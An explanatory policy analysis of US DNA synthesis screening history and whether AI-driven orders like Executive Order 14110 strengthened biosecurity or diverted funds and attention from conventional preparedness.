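# Whether US policy on AI and biology strengthened or diverted conventional biosecurity

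## DNA synthesis screening in the United States before the 2023 AI order

Synthesis screening means checking orders for synthetic DNA or RNA, and the customers who place them, before anyone makes or ships the material. It is part of conventional biosecurity, which also includes laboratory oversight, disease surveillance, vaccines, hospital readiness and other non-AI measures against natural, accidental and deliberate outbreaks. A federal advisory board recommended compulsory screening in 2006, but for almost seventeen years the US government only encouraged it. In October 2023, President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, a broad order on AI that required agencies to make screening a condition of federal research funding.

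AI-bio policy here means government measures that rest wholly or partly on the risk that AI will help people cause biological harm. Such policy strengthened biosecurity if a measure came sooner, became binding or covered more than it otherwise would have. It diverted biosecurity if it took money, staff or political time from other measures. It may also have tied a good rule to an order that the next president would repeal. Judging these effects requires knowing where DNA synthesis screening stood, and where it was heading, before the AI order.

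### How screening works

A provider is a company or facility that makes or sells synthetic DNA or RNA. Jonathan Tucker's *Double-Edged DNA* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2010) describes a researcher who enters a gene's sequence on a website, pays by credit card and receives the material by express mail. Screening adds several checks between payment and delivery. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) set out the US version of these checks in its *Screening Framework Guidance for Providers of Synthetic Double-Stranded DNA* (2010) and rewrote it in its *Screening Framework Guidance for Providers and Users of Synthetic Nucleic Acids* (2023).

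When an order arrives, software compares it with databases of known sequences to find any sequence of concern, a stretch of DNA or RNA that sellers are supposed to flag under screening rules because it is linked to a dangerous pathogen or toxin. In both documents, HHS recommended a method called Best Match, in which the software finds the closest known relative of each part of the order and flags the order if that relative comes from a regulated pathogen or toxin. Checking only the closest relative reduces false alarms because harmless and dangerous microbes share many genes for basic cell functions.

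The provider also checks the customer's name, address and institution, and whether the person or company appears on a government sanctions list. Odd payment or shipping requests count as warning signs.

A flagged order goes to a trained employee, who asks what the material is for and looks for evidence of a real research program. A flag proves little, since vaccine developers need these sequences too. In July 2009, for example, a Japanese government laboratory ordered 30 percent of the genome of Lujo virus, a newly discovered hemorrhagic fever virus, from Blue Heron Biotechnology in Washington State. The company reviewed the order, judged it legitimate and filled it. If doubts remain after a review, the 2023 guidance advises the provider to refuse the order and strongly encourages it to contact the nearest FBI field office. The provider keeps records whatever the outcome. HHS asked providers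 in 2010 to keep them for eight years, and in 2023 for at least three, or longer if the burden is tolerable.

Policy focuses on DNA synthesis because it turns genetic information into physical material. Pathogen genomes are public and molecular biology laboratories are widespread, but few companies sell long DNA. Tucker counted some 50 worldwide in 2010, five of which held more than 80 percent of the market. A rule on a handful of firms therefore reaches thousands of laboratories. Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, call synthesis the key chokepoint for intercepting misuse. They estimate that American buyers account for 30 to 40 percent of world purchases, so a US rule would also put pressure on foreign sellers.

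Screening DNA synthesis orders only partly restricts access to pathogens. A benchtop synthesizer lets users make DNA or RNA in their own laboratories instead of ordering it from a seller, and there are other ways to obtain a pathogen. DiEuliis, Carter and Gronvall (2017), in *Options for Synthetic DNA Order Screening, Revisited*, favored screening but called it "always a partial solution".

### From poliovirus to a lapsed review

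*The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) dates the policy debate to 2002, when scientists at Stony Brook, New York, reported building infectious poliovirus from synthetic DNA. Virologists had known for two decades that a DNA copy of the virus was infectious, but the Stony Brook group started from a published sequence rather than live virus. One of its members told the *New York Times* that the work was a warning about terrorism.

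Companies began screening DNA orders before the government acted. Blue Heron started after the anthrax letters of 2001, and by the mid-2000s many American and European suppliers screened orders, though methods varied and a few firms refused. Companies were motivated partly by self-interest. In 2004 Congress made unauthorized synthesis of the smallpox virus a serious felony, and the law's definition was loose enough that companies worried about innocent orders. The founders of the first industry consortium, formed in 2006, wanted sensible rules in place before anything bad happened.

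In December 2006 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the federal government on research open to misuse, approved a report on the synthesis of select agents, the pathogens and toxins whose possession and transfer US law regulates. The fear was that someone could get around those rules by ordering an agent's DNA instead of the agent itself. The board recommended common, mandatory standards for screening orders, vetting customers and keeping records, and it recommended tying federal funds to the use of compliant vendors. Biden ordered the same kind of funding condition in 2023, which binds only those who accept federal research money.

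The White House convened an interagency group on DNA synthesis screening in June 2007. According to Tucker, the group chose to try voluntary guidelines for a few years. While officials drafted them, gene suppliers disagreed over how to screen orders. In 2009 the two largest, DNA2.0 and GeneArt, proposed replacing human reviewers with an automatic check against a fixed list. Critics called this weaker than existing practice, and the two firms backed down within months. That November they and three other companies founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC), whose members agreed to keep human expert review and reject any order encoding a complete select-agent virus or a working toxin.

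HHS published its final guidance in October 2010. It was voluntary even for federally funded scientists, and in some respects its standards were weaker than the IGSC's. At a workshop on the draft, one participant had warned that a weaker government standard would lead careful companies to lower their own standards to match.

In October 2015, Sarah Carter and Robert Friedman of the J. Craig Venter Institute, a genomics research organization, concluded in *DNA Synthesis and Biosecurity* that a large majority of the industry complied with federal screening guidance. They expected compliance to become harder, however, and suggested two ways to strengthen it. One revived the idea of requiring federal grantees and contractors to buy only from companies that screen. These buyers account for a very large share of the double-stranded DNA sold in the United States, so the requirement would give companies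 a strong incentive to screen. Two years later, DiEuliis and colleagues listed the same idea among their options and noted that the government had "never adopted" it.

In January 2018 Canadian scientists reported building horsepox virus, a relative of smallpox, from synthetic DNA. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy opened a review of the 2010 guidance that year, and HHS held several meetings, but the effort then lapsed for reasons Epstein and colleagues do not give. HHS started again with a request for comments in the Federal Register (2020) on 26 August 2020, during the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic and more than two years before the release of ChatGPT.

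### What was already moving

Maryland and California tried to legislate while HHS worked. Maryland's bill to certify providers failed in April 2021, after a technology trade group argued for federal regulation instead of a patchwork of state laws. The California Legislature's *AB70* would have required providers to join the IGSC or prove to the state that they screened as well as IGSC members. From 2025, it would also have required recipients of state resources to use only those providers. The governor vetoed it in October 2021 (Office of the Governor, 2021).

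A second California bill passed, but only after legislators weakened it. The spring version, summarized in the Assembly Committee on Higher Education's *AB 1963* (2022), would have let California State University campuses buy only from IGSC members. The final text, the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 1963* (2022), became law that August and requires the university to write purchasing guidance and consider the consortium's criteria. The legislature only asked the University of California to do the same, and it issued guidance in April 2023. The law therefore applied to some buyers in one state and placed no duty on sellers. It is still the only American screening statute that Mehta and Hopkins list as in effect.

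Their list also gives a rough measure of federal attention, with three actions from 2006 to 2018 and 18 from 2022 on. Six of the 18 came before the AI order, including two Senate bills on gene synthesis in July 2023, one of which had a companion in the House. The tally counts letters and reports as well as rules, and it omits HHS's own revision, so it measures interest better than substance. Some of that interest involved AI. One of the six actions was an October 2022 letter in which Representative Anna Eshoo, who later sponsored the House bill, urged the White House to address biosecurity risks from AI.

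HHS's revision of its screening guidance began with a 2020 request for public comment. Most respondents wanted the guidance to cover more agents, shorter sequences, and every type of synthetic DNA and RNA. HHS put much of this into a draft on 29 April 2022 and published the final guidance on 13 October 2023, 17 days before Biden signed the AI order.

| | 2010 guidance | 2023 guidance |
|---|---|---|
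| Material covered | All orders of double-stranded DNA, with methods able to find a sequence of concern as short as 200 base pairs | DNA and RNA, single- or double-stranded, from 200 nucleotides, falling to 50 within three years |
| Agents covered | Select agents; for foreign orders, also pathogens and toxins on the export-control list | Both lists and, as soon as practical, any sequence known to contribute to disease or toxicity |
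| Who is responsible | Providers | Providers, resellers, research institutions, individual users and makers of benchtop synthesizers |
| Legal force | Voluntary | Recommendations only |

HHS had already made substantial progress on three of the four rows before the AI order. It justified its revision by citing advances in DNA synthesis, the spread of benchtop machines and the ease of converting one kind of genetic material into another. It did not cite AI, so concern about AI is unlikely to explain the wider scope. The last row had not changed in substance since 2010. Select-agent and export-control law bound sellers throughout, but no federal rule required providers to screen orders or grantees to buy from providers that did. Any effect of AI concerns must therefore have been on this last row or on how quickly recommendations became practice.

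### Why it took so long

The guidance stayed narrow for so long because scientists knew too little about which DNA sequences were dangerous. The 2006 board observed that researchers disagreed about how to define a sequence associated with a select agent. When commenters asked HHS in 2010 for a broader definition, or for a government database of dangerous sequences, it replied that knowledge of what makes a microbe harmful was too limited for clear criteria. A National Academies study that year likewise found that nobody could reliably predict from a sequence whether an organism would cause disease. In 2023 HHS still conceded that a full database "may not yet exist". This lack of knowledge is a much weaker explanation for why the guidance stayed voluntary, since the law already listed select agents and the government could have made screening for them a condition of funding.

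In 2007, US officials worried that binding rules on DNA synthesis screening would impede research, handicap American suppliers against foreign ones, and age badly in a fast-changing field. Guidance needed no new regulatory machinery and was, in principle, easy to revise. It was a reasonable first step, and Tucker suggested in 2010 that governments could follow it by requiring publicly funded scientists to buy from compliant suppliers. The US government did not do so, probably in part because widespread voluntary compliance made the requirement look less urgent. It also left the guidance unrevised for thirteen years.

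The price of synthetic DNA kept falling while the cost of screening held roughly steady, so screening took a growing share of each sale. Tucker had argued earlier that screening was so cheap that no company could undercut its rivals by skipping it, but DiEuliis and colleagues later warned that companies that screened risked becoming uncompetitive. They traced most of the expense to ambiguous orders, which need a trained person's judgment. This cost gives companies a reason to resist new duties, but it also supports making screening a condition of federal funding, because every firm selling to federally funded laboratories, including foreign firms, would then bear the same cost.

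People disagreed about how serious the threat was. Skeptics held that building a pathogen takes hands-on skill that can't be downloaded, and that someone who wants one has other ways to get it. They had some evidence, since by 2010 Blue Heron's reviewers had looked at many pathogen sequences without identifying one malicious customer. That record is consistent with either a small threat or an effective deterrent, and in 2017 DiEuliis and colleagues could find no data on how many orders companies flagged or referred to the authorities, or on whether screening deterred anyone. The disagreement remained unresolved in 2026. Epstein and colleagues describe one camp that regards screening requirements as largely performative, another that values them mainly as liability protection for the industry, and a third that fears an engineered pandemic and cites AI-assisted instruction and design as the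 reason to screen everyone.

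## The case that concern about AI strengthened biosecurity

The timing is the best evidence that concern about AI helped. Presidents Bush, Obama and Trump left office without imposing the funding condition that the advisory board had recommended in 2006. Biden imposed it in an executive order on AI, less than three weeks after HHS had again issued only voluntary guidance.

Supporters can add that synthesis screening is worth having even if AI gives attackers little help, because people could misuse synthetic DNA long before chatbots existed. On this view, concern about AI also led officials to address an older risk. Biosecurity specialists saw Biden's AI order as an opportunity. Analysts at CSET, a technology-policy center at Georgetown University, thought readers might be surprised to find DNA synthesis in an AI order, and welcomed a safeguard that experts had recommended "for nearly two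 decades". Nine days after Biden signed the order, Tom Inglesby, who directs the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, urged a Senate subcommittee to build on the order's "strong foundation".

### What the order required

The order, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023), deals with biology in several parts of Section 4. One way to sort these provisions is by whether each duty would still make sense if AI gave no help to anyone planning an attack.

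| Part | Who had to act | Task | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.4(b)(i) | White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) | Within 180 days, write a screening framework, with criteria for identifying dangerous sequences and standard ways to check orders and customers | Conventional |
| 4.4(b)(ii) | National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) | Within 180 days, start work with industry on technical specifications, database security and ways to check that providers conform | Conventional |
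| 4.4(b)(iii) | Agencies that fund life-science research | Within 180 days of the framework, make buying from providers that follow it a condition of funding | Conventional |
| 4.4(b)(iv) | Department of Homeland Security | Within 180 days of the framework, design stress tests of screening, then report every year | Conventional |
| 4.4(a)(i) | Department of Homeland Security | Within 180 days, evaluate how AI could help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and recommend rules for AI models | Specific to AI |
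| 4.4(a)(ii) | Department of Defense | Within 120 days, hire the National Academies to study how AI could raise or lower biological risks | Specific to AI |
| 4.2 | Department of Commerce | Within 90 days, make developers of the most powerful models report on their training, security and safety tests | Specific to AI |
| 4.1 | NIST and the Department of Energy | Within 270 days, plan or launch work on tests for dangerous AI capabilities, including biological ones | Specific to AI |
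| 4.7 | Chief Data Officer Council, then all agencies | Review federal data that could help someone build such weapons, for instance by training an AI model on it | Mostly specific to AI |

Biden justified the order's four screening duties on the grounds that AI could "substantially" increase the risk of people misusing synthetic DNA and RNA, but none of them depends on AI having that effect. The order applied to providers only indirectly, through grants. OSTP would describe good screening, and agencies' grant terms would require grantees to buy only from companies that followed it, so companies would have to screen to sell to those grantees.

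The AI provisions mainly gathered information about a risk. Until Commerce set its own thresholds, developers had to report on any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, or more than 10^23 if it was trained mainly on biological sequences. They also had to report any tests of whether a model made it easier for non-state groups to develop, acquire or use biological weapons. These reports might have led to rules on models later, but they would not have stopped a dangerous shipment of DNA.

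Section 4 contains nothing on disease surveillance, vaccines or hospital readiness. If the order strengthened conventional biosecurity, it did so in synthesis screening alone.

### The 2024 Framework

OSTP (2024) released the Framework on 29 April 2024, six months after the order, and presented screening as a way to limit the misuse of "AI-enabled biotechnologies". Recipients of federal money for life-science research could buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and benchtop synthesizers, only from sellers that met the Framework's requirements, according to *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a summary from ASPR, the HHS preparedness office. The rule did not apply to buyers without federal money.

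Sellers certified their own compliance with the Framework. Someone authorized to answer for the company had to sign a statement that it followed the Framework, update the statement by 1 January each year, and promise to notify customers if the company stopped. According to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Frequently Asked Questions*, OSTP planned only to "explore" independent audits. The closest thing to an outside check was Homeland Security's stress testing. Shortly before the Framework came out, Representative Brownley's office (2024) sent a letter asking for regular tests in which outsiders would try to order sequences of concern. Five Republican and five Democratic members of Congress signed it, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), a think tank that campaigns for mandatory screening.

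The Framework had two phases. In the first, agencies had to publish their funding terms by 26 April 2025, and applicants for new grants had to meet them from then on. OSTP had planned to start in October 2024 but added a grace period. Providers had to check every stretch of 200 nucleotides, the letters of DNA or RNA. They had to use HHS's Best Match method to flag regulated agents, but could ignore a stretch identical to one in an unregulated organism.

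From 13 October 2026, the length of sequence screened would fall to 50 nucleotides. Providers would also check a customer's orders together and try to screen for harmful sequences from unregulated organisms. Makers of benchtop synthesizers would build screening into their machines.

Most of this technical content, including the three-year deadline for 50-nucleotide screening, came from HHS's 2023 guidance. The AI order supplied the obligation.

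OSTP narrowed its screening requirements slightly in September 2024. Some sequences from regulated agents meet the definition of a sequence of concern but pose no known risk of disease or poisoning. OSTP let providers exempt these from the check on whether the customer had a legitimate use for them. The exemption probably made compliance cheaper, but providers had to judge for themselves which sequences were harmless. OSTP also made clear that providers should check every customer's identity, whatever the order.

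CSET's analysts expected the funding condition to cover most biological research, but noted that it would not cover a lone attacker without federal money and that closing this gap would take a law. Mehta and Hopkins cite an estimate that 75 percent of American life-science research has federal funding. The effect on providers was probably wider still, because those that signed the statement also had to screen private customers' orders.

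### How far later advocates relied on AI

If AI was essential to the case for screening, we would expect later advocates to have relied on it. The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (NSCEB), a bipartisan body that Congress assigned in 2022 to advise on biotechnology and national security, hardly did. Its final report, *Charting the Future of Biotechnology* (2025), is mainly an argument about China. The commissioners warned that the United States was falling behind and asked for at least $15 billion over five years to catch up. In their summary, they mostly describe AI as a technology that speeds up biology and that Chinese companies use well.

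The chapter *Protect Against the Harms of Biotechnology* criticized the government for taking 13 years to update its guidance on synthesis screening. It also objected that the resulting frameworks covered only federal research and that standards were still voluntary in February 2025. According to the chapter, industry wanted a "measured, enforceable, and standardized approach". The chapter proposed a new body in the Department of Commerce to enforce synthesis screening, modernize the select-agent rules and license high-containment laboratories.

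AI plays a small part in that chapter. The commissioners named AI-powered protein design as one of several techniques that were making old policies obsolete, and cited ChatGPT as a technology to which the government reacted late. They wanted to hurry because of China's progress.

Biosecurity was also a small part of what the Commission wanted. The Federation of American Scientists' *Position on National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology Final Report* (2025) counts 49 recommendations, one of which is the proposal for the new Commerce body. The Commission's funding table puts the cost of that proposal at $1.04 billion out of $15.142 billion, or about 7 percent, and screening would have been only one of the new body's jobs. The Commission wanted $5 billion for research to make biology predictable to engineer.

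AI mattered more in an open letter of June 2026. Two think tanks, the Institute for Progress and the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), organized the letter, which came out late on 3 June, according to GEN's *Open Letter* (2026). NSCEB (2026) counted 69 signatories that week, and more joined later. They included the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft AI and two DNA sellers, Twist Bioscience and Ansa Biotechnologies. Former White House biosecurity officials also signed, as did Sayash Kapoor, co-author of the skeptical book *AI Snake Oil*.

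FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) asked Congress to require screening by everyone who sells synthetic DNA or the machines that make it. It also called for sellers to record orders, so that investigators could trace a threat that screening had missed. The signatories wrote that scientists and governments had recognized the biosecurity case for decades, and that support for screening "does not depend on any particular view of AI".

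The signatories, however, acted that year because of AI. AI systems now outperform PhD-level virologists on questions about laboratory procedures in the virologists' own fields. The signatories called the evidence on present-day threats "genuinely mixed", but thought the knowledge barriers to biological weapons might well erode.

AI companies have an obvious interest in a safeguard that falls on DNA sellers rather than on their own models, but this objection is weaker because DNA sellers also signed the open letter. Later in June, Senator Ossoff's office (2026) cited the letter when it wrote to OSTP, and it also warned that malicious actors could use advances in AI to develop dangerous pathogens.

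### What the count of federal actions shows

Mehta and Hopkins's tally of federal actions rose from three to 18 as AI was becoming a public worry. Sorting the 18 by date and type makes the rise look like weaker evidence of AI's influence than the timing alone suggests.

| Type of action | Before the AI order (from September 2022) | From the AI order to January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Executive orders | 1 | 2 |
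| Screening framework | 0 | 1 |
| Bills | 2 | 3 |
| Strategies and reports | 2 | 3 |
| Letters from members of Congress | 1 | 1 |
| NIST announcements and publications | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 6 | 12 |

The rise began in September 2022, more than a year before the AI order. From then on, federal bodies and legislators took about one action every ten weeks, both before and after the order. There is no sign that the order quickened the pace, though the numbers are small. The tally omits HHS's draft and final guidance, which would raise the pre-order total from six to eight.

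Concern about AI could have prompted action on biosecurity before the order, and in one case it clearly did. Representative Eshoo sent her letter on AI and biosecurity on 18 October 2022 (DataGuidance, *Congresswoman Eshoo sends letter to the NSA and OSTP*, 2022), six weeks before the release of ChatGPT.

The following July she and Senator Ed Markey introduced the Securing Gene Synthesis Act, which Americans for Responsible Innovation describes as the first proposal for mandatory screening standards. Judging by her letter, AI was probably among her reasons. Senators John Hickenlooper and Ted Budd had introduced a separate gene synthesis bill three days earlier.

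The other early actions belong to biotechnology and biodefense policy. The White House's National Biodefense Strategy, released the day Eshoo sent her letter, recommended better screening of orders and a system for reporting suspicious ones, according to *Securing Commercial Nucleic Acid Synthesis*. Only four of the 18 actions on the list have AI in their titles.

The Framework and Brownley's letter of April 2024 are also clearly linked to concern about AI. OSTP wrote the Framework because of the AI order. In the press release about the letter, *Brownley Leads Bipartisan Bicameral Effort to Establish Biosecurity Guardrails in DNA Research*, Representative Rich McCormick said he supported the effort because of the need to stop malicious people from using AI. Four months later, he and Representative Yadira Caraveo introduced a bill on standards for synthesis screening. Concern about AI evidently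 led some legislators to support biosecurity measures, though probably not most of those who did.

Few of the 18 actions were binding. Mehta and Hopkins list no federal bill as having become law, and letters, strategies and reports create no duties. Only three actions imposed a screening requirement or directed agencies to write one: the AI order, the Framework that followed from it, and President Trump's May 2025 order telling agencies to revise or replace the Framework. The count is therefore poor evidence that AI caused the surge of interest. It fits much better with the narrower claim that AI was behind the one step that gave screening legal force.

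### Would screening have become a requirement without AI?

Mehta and Hopkins treat AI as one of several causes. They use a model from the political scientist John Kingdon, in which policy changes when a recognized problem, a workable solution and favorable politics come together. They think AI, laboratory reconstructions of pathogens and the COVID-19 pandemic made people see the problem. They attribute the favorable politics to foreign weapons programs and support from industry. The model is good for describing how these causes combined, but it can't show which were necessary.

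COVID-19 may explain the start of the rise. HHS reopened its guidance in the pandemic's first year, when biosecurity was getting more political attention than it had in a long time. But three years of that attention led only to another set of voluntary recommendations.

Foreign weapons programs also became more prominent. US intelligence agencies first said publicly in 2021 that North Korea had produced biological weapons agents, and from 2022 their annual assessments regularly covered Russia, China and Iran as well. This helps explain why screening appeared in defense strategies. It is a weak reason to make screening a condition of research grants, because a government with its own weapons program hardly depends on what American grantees buy.

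Industry support can't by itself explain why the requirement came in October 2023, because leading DNA companies had wanted sensible rules since 2006. Their support did remove an obstacle, and Mehta and Hopkins rightly call it unusual for companies to welcome requirements.

Concern about AI better explains when screening became a condition of funding. Epstein and colleagues describe the AI order as the step that turned HHS's voluntary screening guidance into funding requirements. Biden had signed an executive order on biotechnology and biomanufacturing in September 2022, which would have been a suitable place for a funding condition, but screening stayed voluntary. He imposed the condition thirteen months later through the AI order.

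Timing may also explain the gap between the two orders. HHS had not finished its guidance in September 2022, but it had just done so by October 2023. Officials may have been waiting for a finished standard before requiring anyone to follow it, in which case the AI order was the next suitable place for the requirement. Both explanations could be true, and the public record doesn't show how much weight each deserves.

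A screening requirement would probably have come eventually. By mid-2023 it had sponsors in both chambers of Congress, a nearly finished technical standard and little industry opposition. But the 2023 bills did not become law, and the 2018 review had shown how easily work on screening could lapse without a deadline. The AI order set several deadlines, and OSTP met the first almost to the day. Concern about AI seems likely to have brought the requirement forward by an unknown number of years, while adding little to what screening covered.

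Trump's order of May 2025, which concerned the safety of biological research, directed agencies to revise or replace a Framework that already existed because of the AI order. It therefore does not prove that a president would have required screening anyway. His administration also kept the AI argument for screening. Transformer's *AI and synthetic DNA could be a lethal combination* reported that it included synthesis screening in its AI Action Plan.

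## The case that it diverted attention and resources

While synthesis screening was becoming a condition of federal grants, other parts of conventional biosecurity lost money and staff. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump aims to rebuild defenses against bioweapons as AI fears rise* (2026), federal biosecurity spending peaked in 2024 and fell slightly in President Trump's first year back in office. A White House team of up to 30 biosecurity specialists shrank, and at times nobody there worked solely on biosecurity.

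Concern about AI might have contributed to this decline by drawing money, staff or political attention away from other defenses. It might also have narrowed policy to the threats that AI makes vivid, leaving less focus on laboratory accidents, existing stocks of pathogens and outbreak detection.

*Possible Is Not Plausible* (Arnold and Mauroni, 2026) objects that hypothetical AI-enabled bioweapons dominate the headlines while Russia uses the chemical agent chloropicrin in Ukraine and China's military rethinks biological warfare. It adds that more threats now have to share the same funding. But April Arnold, an arms-control specialist, and Al Mauroni, an analyst of military chemical and biological defense, mainly want to protect defenses against existing weapons, and they say little about influenza or Ebola.

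### Money and staff

There is little evidence that AI-bio work took money from ordinary preparedness. The best official figures are in ASPR's *Public Health Emergency Medical Countermeasures Enterprise Multiyear Budget* (2026), which covers the vaccines, drugs and tests that HHS agencies develop, approve and stockpile for emergencies. It compares what Congress provided for fiscal year 2025 with what the president requested for 2026.

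| Part of HHS | Main task | 2025, enacted | 2026, requested | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA) | Late-stage development of vaccines and drugs | $2,148 million | $1,783 million | −17% |
| Strategic National Stockpile | Buying and storing supplies | $980 million | $750 million | −23% |
| National Institutes of Health (NIH) | Early research | $2,852 million | $3,497 million | +23% |
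| Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), relevant programs | Disease surveillance and laboratory testing | $440 million | $410 million | −7% |
| Food and Drug Administration | Review and approval | $261 million | $234 million | −10% |

The president's request kept the total at about $6.7 billion. NIH would gain $645 million and the other four would lose about $650 million combined, which would in effect move money from late development and stockpiling to early medical research. Congress sets the final amounts.

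HHS agencies estimated that they would need $66.9 billion from 2025 to 2029, and that they would fall $33.5 billion short if funding stayed at the requested level. That estimate does not account for competing priorities. ASPR acknowledged that appropriations had never covered the full requirement, so the shortage predates concern about AI.

The available figures for AI-bio work are far smaller. *Biodefense Blind Spot* (Nabi, 2026) reported that the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security wanted at least $8 million to $10 million a year for NIST's work on AI safety. If Congress had taken $10 million from BARDA for that work, it would account for less than 3 percent of BARDA's proposed cut. The NIST center that tests AI models for biological risks also faced a proposed 35 percent cut.

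Money was also short for synthesis screening. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (Wang 2026), a Chinese summary of a report in *Science*, relayed experts' reactions to the 2026 Policy. Drew Endy of Stanford was unsure that NIST would get the funds to carry it out. Kevin Esvelt of MIT expected the policy to give institutions' biosafety officers much more work. Because these officers also try to prevent ordinary laboratory accidents, this is the most concrete way screening could take staff time from other safety work. The policy was only a week old, so nobody could yet say how much time screening would take.

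The cuts to preparedness had other stated causes. The Council on Strategic Risks, a security think tank, attributed the damage to general program cuts and reorganizations within agencies. At the White House, the administration removed everyone from the Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy, which was supposed to lead the response to major outbreaks, and closed a health security unit in the National Security Council. Former officials gave The Philadelphia Inquirer similar reasons for those losses.

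The Atlantic Council's *How the White House can get ahead of the next biological threat* gives a more sympathetic account of part of this. The administration ended the division between pandemic work and other biodefense work by moving the former into the National Security Council, where other biodefense staff already worked. But it was also determined to shrink the council, which left fewer people to do the combined job.

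The staff cuts probably slowed AI-bio policy as well. Trump set an August 2025 deadline for replacing the 2024 Framework, but a year later the replacement had still not appeared. By then the White House was relying on a few people, who kept changing, including a part-timer from the research organization RAND and a junior fellow without a security clearance. If AI had been drawing staff away from conventional biosecurity, we would expect those staff to be working on AI-bio policy.

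Disease surveillance suffered too. Infection Control Today's *US Biodefense Policy Under Scrutiny* (2026), an opinion article, cited CDC databases that had stopped updating or operating and asked why an administration that regarded the COVID-19 virus as engineered would dismantle its biodefenses. Fear of engineered pathogens evidently did not protect these programs, but that does not mean it diverted money from them.

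Congress let important parts of the Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act lapse on 30 September 2023. The act authorizes much of the federal preparedness system, including grants to states and hospitals. The lapse came a month before Biden signed the AI order, so the order can't have caused it, though work on AI may later have taken up time that legislators needed to renew the act. Funding can continue after an authorization lapses. According to Nabi, CDC's main preparedness grants to states and localities still received $735 million in fiscal 2024.

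Some work on AI also supports ordinary preparedness. The Pentagon is using AI to develop defenses against future pandemics faster, in part by analyzing billions of small changes to antibodies to find responses to new coronavirus variants. Funding for such a project would count as AI spending in one budget table and as pandemic preparedness in another.

### Political attention

The critics have a better case on attention. After holding a biosecurity workshop in March 2026, the Center for Global Security Research (CGSR) at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory wrote that the combination of AI and biology had gone from a "boutique issue" two years earlier to "center stage" (CGSR 2026). It also reported that many experts thought the United States was more vulnerable to biological threats than ever. Interest in AI therefore grew while the institutions that deal with outbreaks and attacks were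 getting weaker.

In Arnold and Mauroni's explanation, the loss of expertise came before the alarm about AI. Congress ended an annual report on countering weapons proliferation in 2013, the Pentagon closed an advisory committee on reducing such threats in 2019, and a series of conferences that brought technical and policy staff together stopped after 2023. With fewer specialists involved, they argue, people from other fields filled the gap with untested worst-case scenarios. On this account, alarm about AI is partly a result of neglect, and playing it down would not bring the specialists back. Their remedies mostly concern expertise and data. They want more contact between technical communities, and they want companies to fund a database of past attacks that lost its federal funding in 2024.

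Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins made a milder complaint when the 2026 Policy came out. According to Wang, she considered screening necessary but only one tool among many, and wanted more resources for vaccines, hospital readiness and other preparations that would help in any pandemic, natural or deliberate. She also worried that regulators were concentrating on synthetic DNA when there are other ways to obtain a dangerous pathogen.

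Gronvall's concern is that a government that finally acts on screening may feel it has dealt with biosecurity, while the measures that would save the most lives in an outbreak still lack funds. She did not say that screening had taken money from vaccines or hospitals. Her view was not a reaction to AI, since she had made the same point about screening in the 2017 paper with DiEuliis and Carter. The worry is reasonable, but it would apply just as well if officials had adopted screening for a reason other than AI.

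Nabi, a physician and policy researcher, argues the opposite, that spending on natural pandemics crowds out defenses against deliberate attacks. He says Washington treats the two as one problem and then spends almost everything on natural pandemics. He puts pandemic preparedness at about $20 billion in fiscal 2024, mostly for vaccine technology, clinical trials and disease surveillance. In his view this leaves too little for monitoring DNA orders, tracking unusual purchases of equipment and working out who was behind an attack. The 2022 National Biodefense Strategy set targets such as developing a vaccine within 100 days, but he found nothing in it about attribution.

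His strongest argument is that a deliberate attacker can adapt. Unlike a natural virus, one made by an attacker might be designed to get around a stockpiled drug, and AI could help with the design. Natural outbreaks also have no culprit for public health agencies to identify and deter. These differences justify some separate spending.

The budget comparison is less convincing. A large pandemic budget next to a small AI budget doesn't show that the first took money from the second, just as more AI headlines don't show that they took attention from anything else. Much of the $20 billion also buys protection against both kinds of threat. Hospitals need beds, staff and protective equipment however an outbreak starts, and some newer surveillance methods read all the genetic material in a sample instead of looking only for known pathogens. HHS agencies already favor such general tools. In ASPR's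 budget, emerging diseases and products that work against several threats make up about 65 percent of the five-year need.

The same document is good evidence against the broader claim that engineered threats have displaced natural ones. HHS's analyses rank emerging respiratory diseases and drug-resistant infections highest, and pandemic influenza is the largest single item. Outside government, a working group convened by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in fall 2025 also focused on general defenses. CSIS's *Protecting Americans from Biological Threats* lists surveillance, laboratory safety and security, the decline of biodefense institutions, and response and recovery.

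Natural outbreaks can still draw attention when they happen. The White House revived its empty pandemic office in spring 2026 as Ebola spread in Africa. AI has been better at holding attention between outbreaks, partly because each new model gives companies and journalists another occasion to discuss it, while hospitals and disease surveillance have no similar recurring event.

### The range of threats

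Nobody appears to have argued in print that concern about AI made US officials neglect laboratory accidents, pathogen stocks or detection. Gronvall's remark about other routes comes closest. Biden's AI order left out most of conventional biosecurity, but an order on AI was unlikely to include a plan for hospitals, and the broader 2022 biodefense strategy was still in place when he signed the order.

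The Federation of American Scientists' *Transforming American Biosecurity* (2026) makes the related criticism that each agency recognizes only the problems its existing tools can handle, which it calls a "streetlight effect". Lists of known pathogens, for example, encourage officials to look for those pathogens and make it harder to weigh other risks. The paper also says that calls to reform the select-agent program remain unanswered and that updating oversight of research open to misuse took ten years. Most of that delay came before AI was a major concern.

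Edward You represented the FBI when HHS was writing its 2010 guidance. In *Biosecurity for the Age of AI* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2026), he recalls that officials had to ask what people were ordering and with what intent, but did much less on intent because they knew more about sequences than about human behavior. Screening therefore had a narrow technical focus at least a decade before AI became a reason for it.

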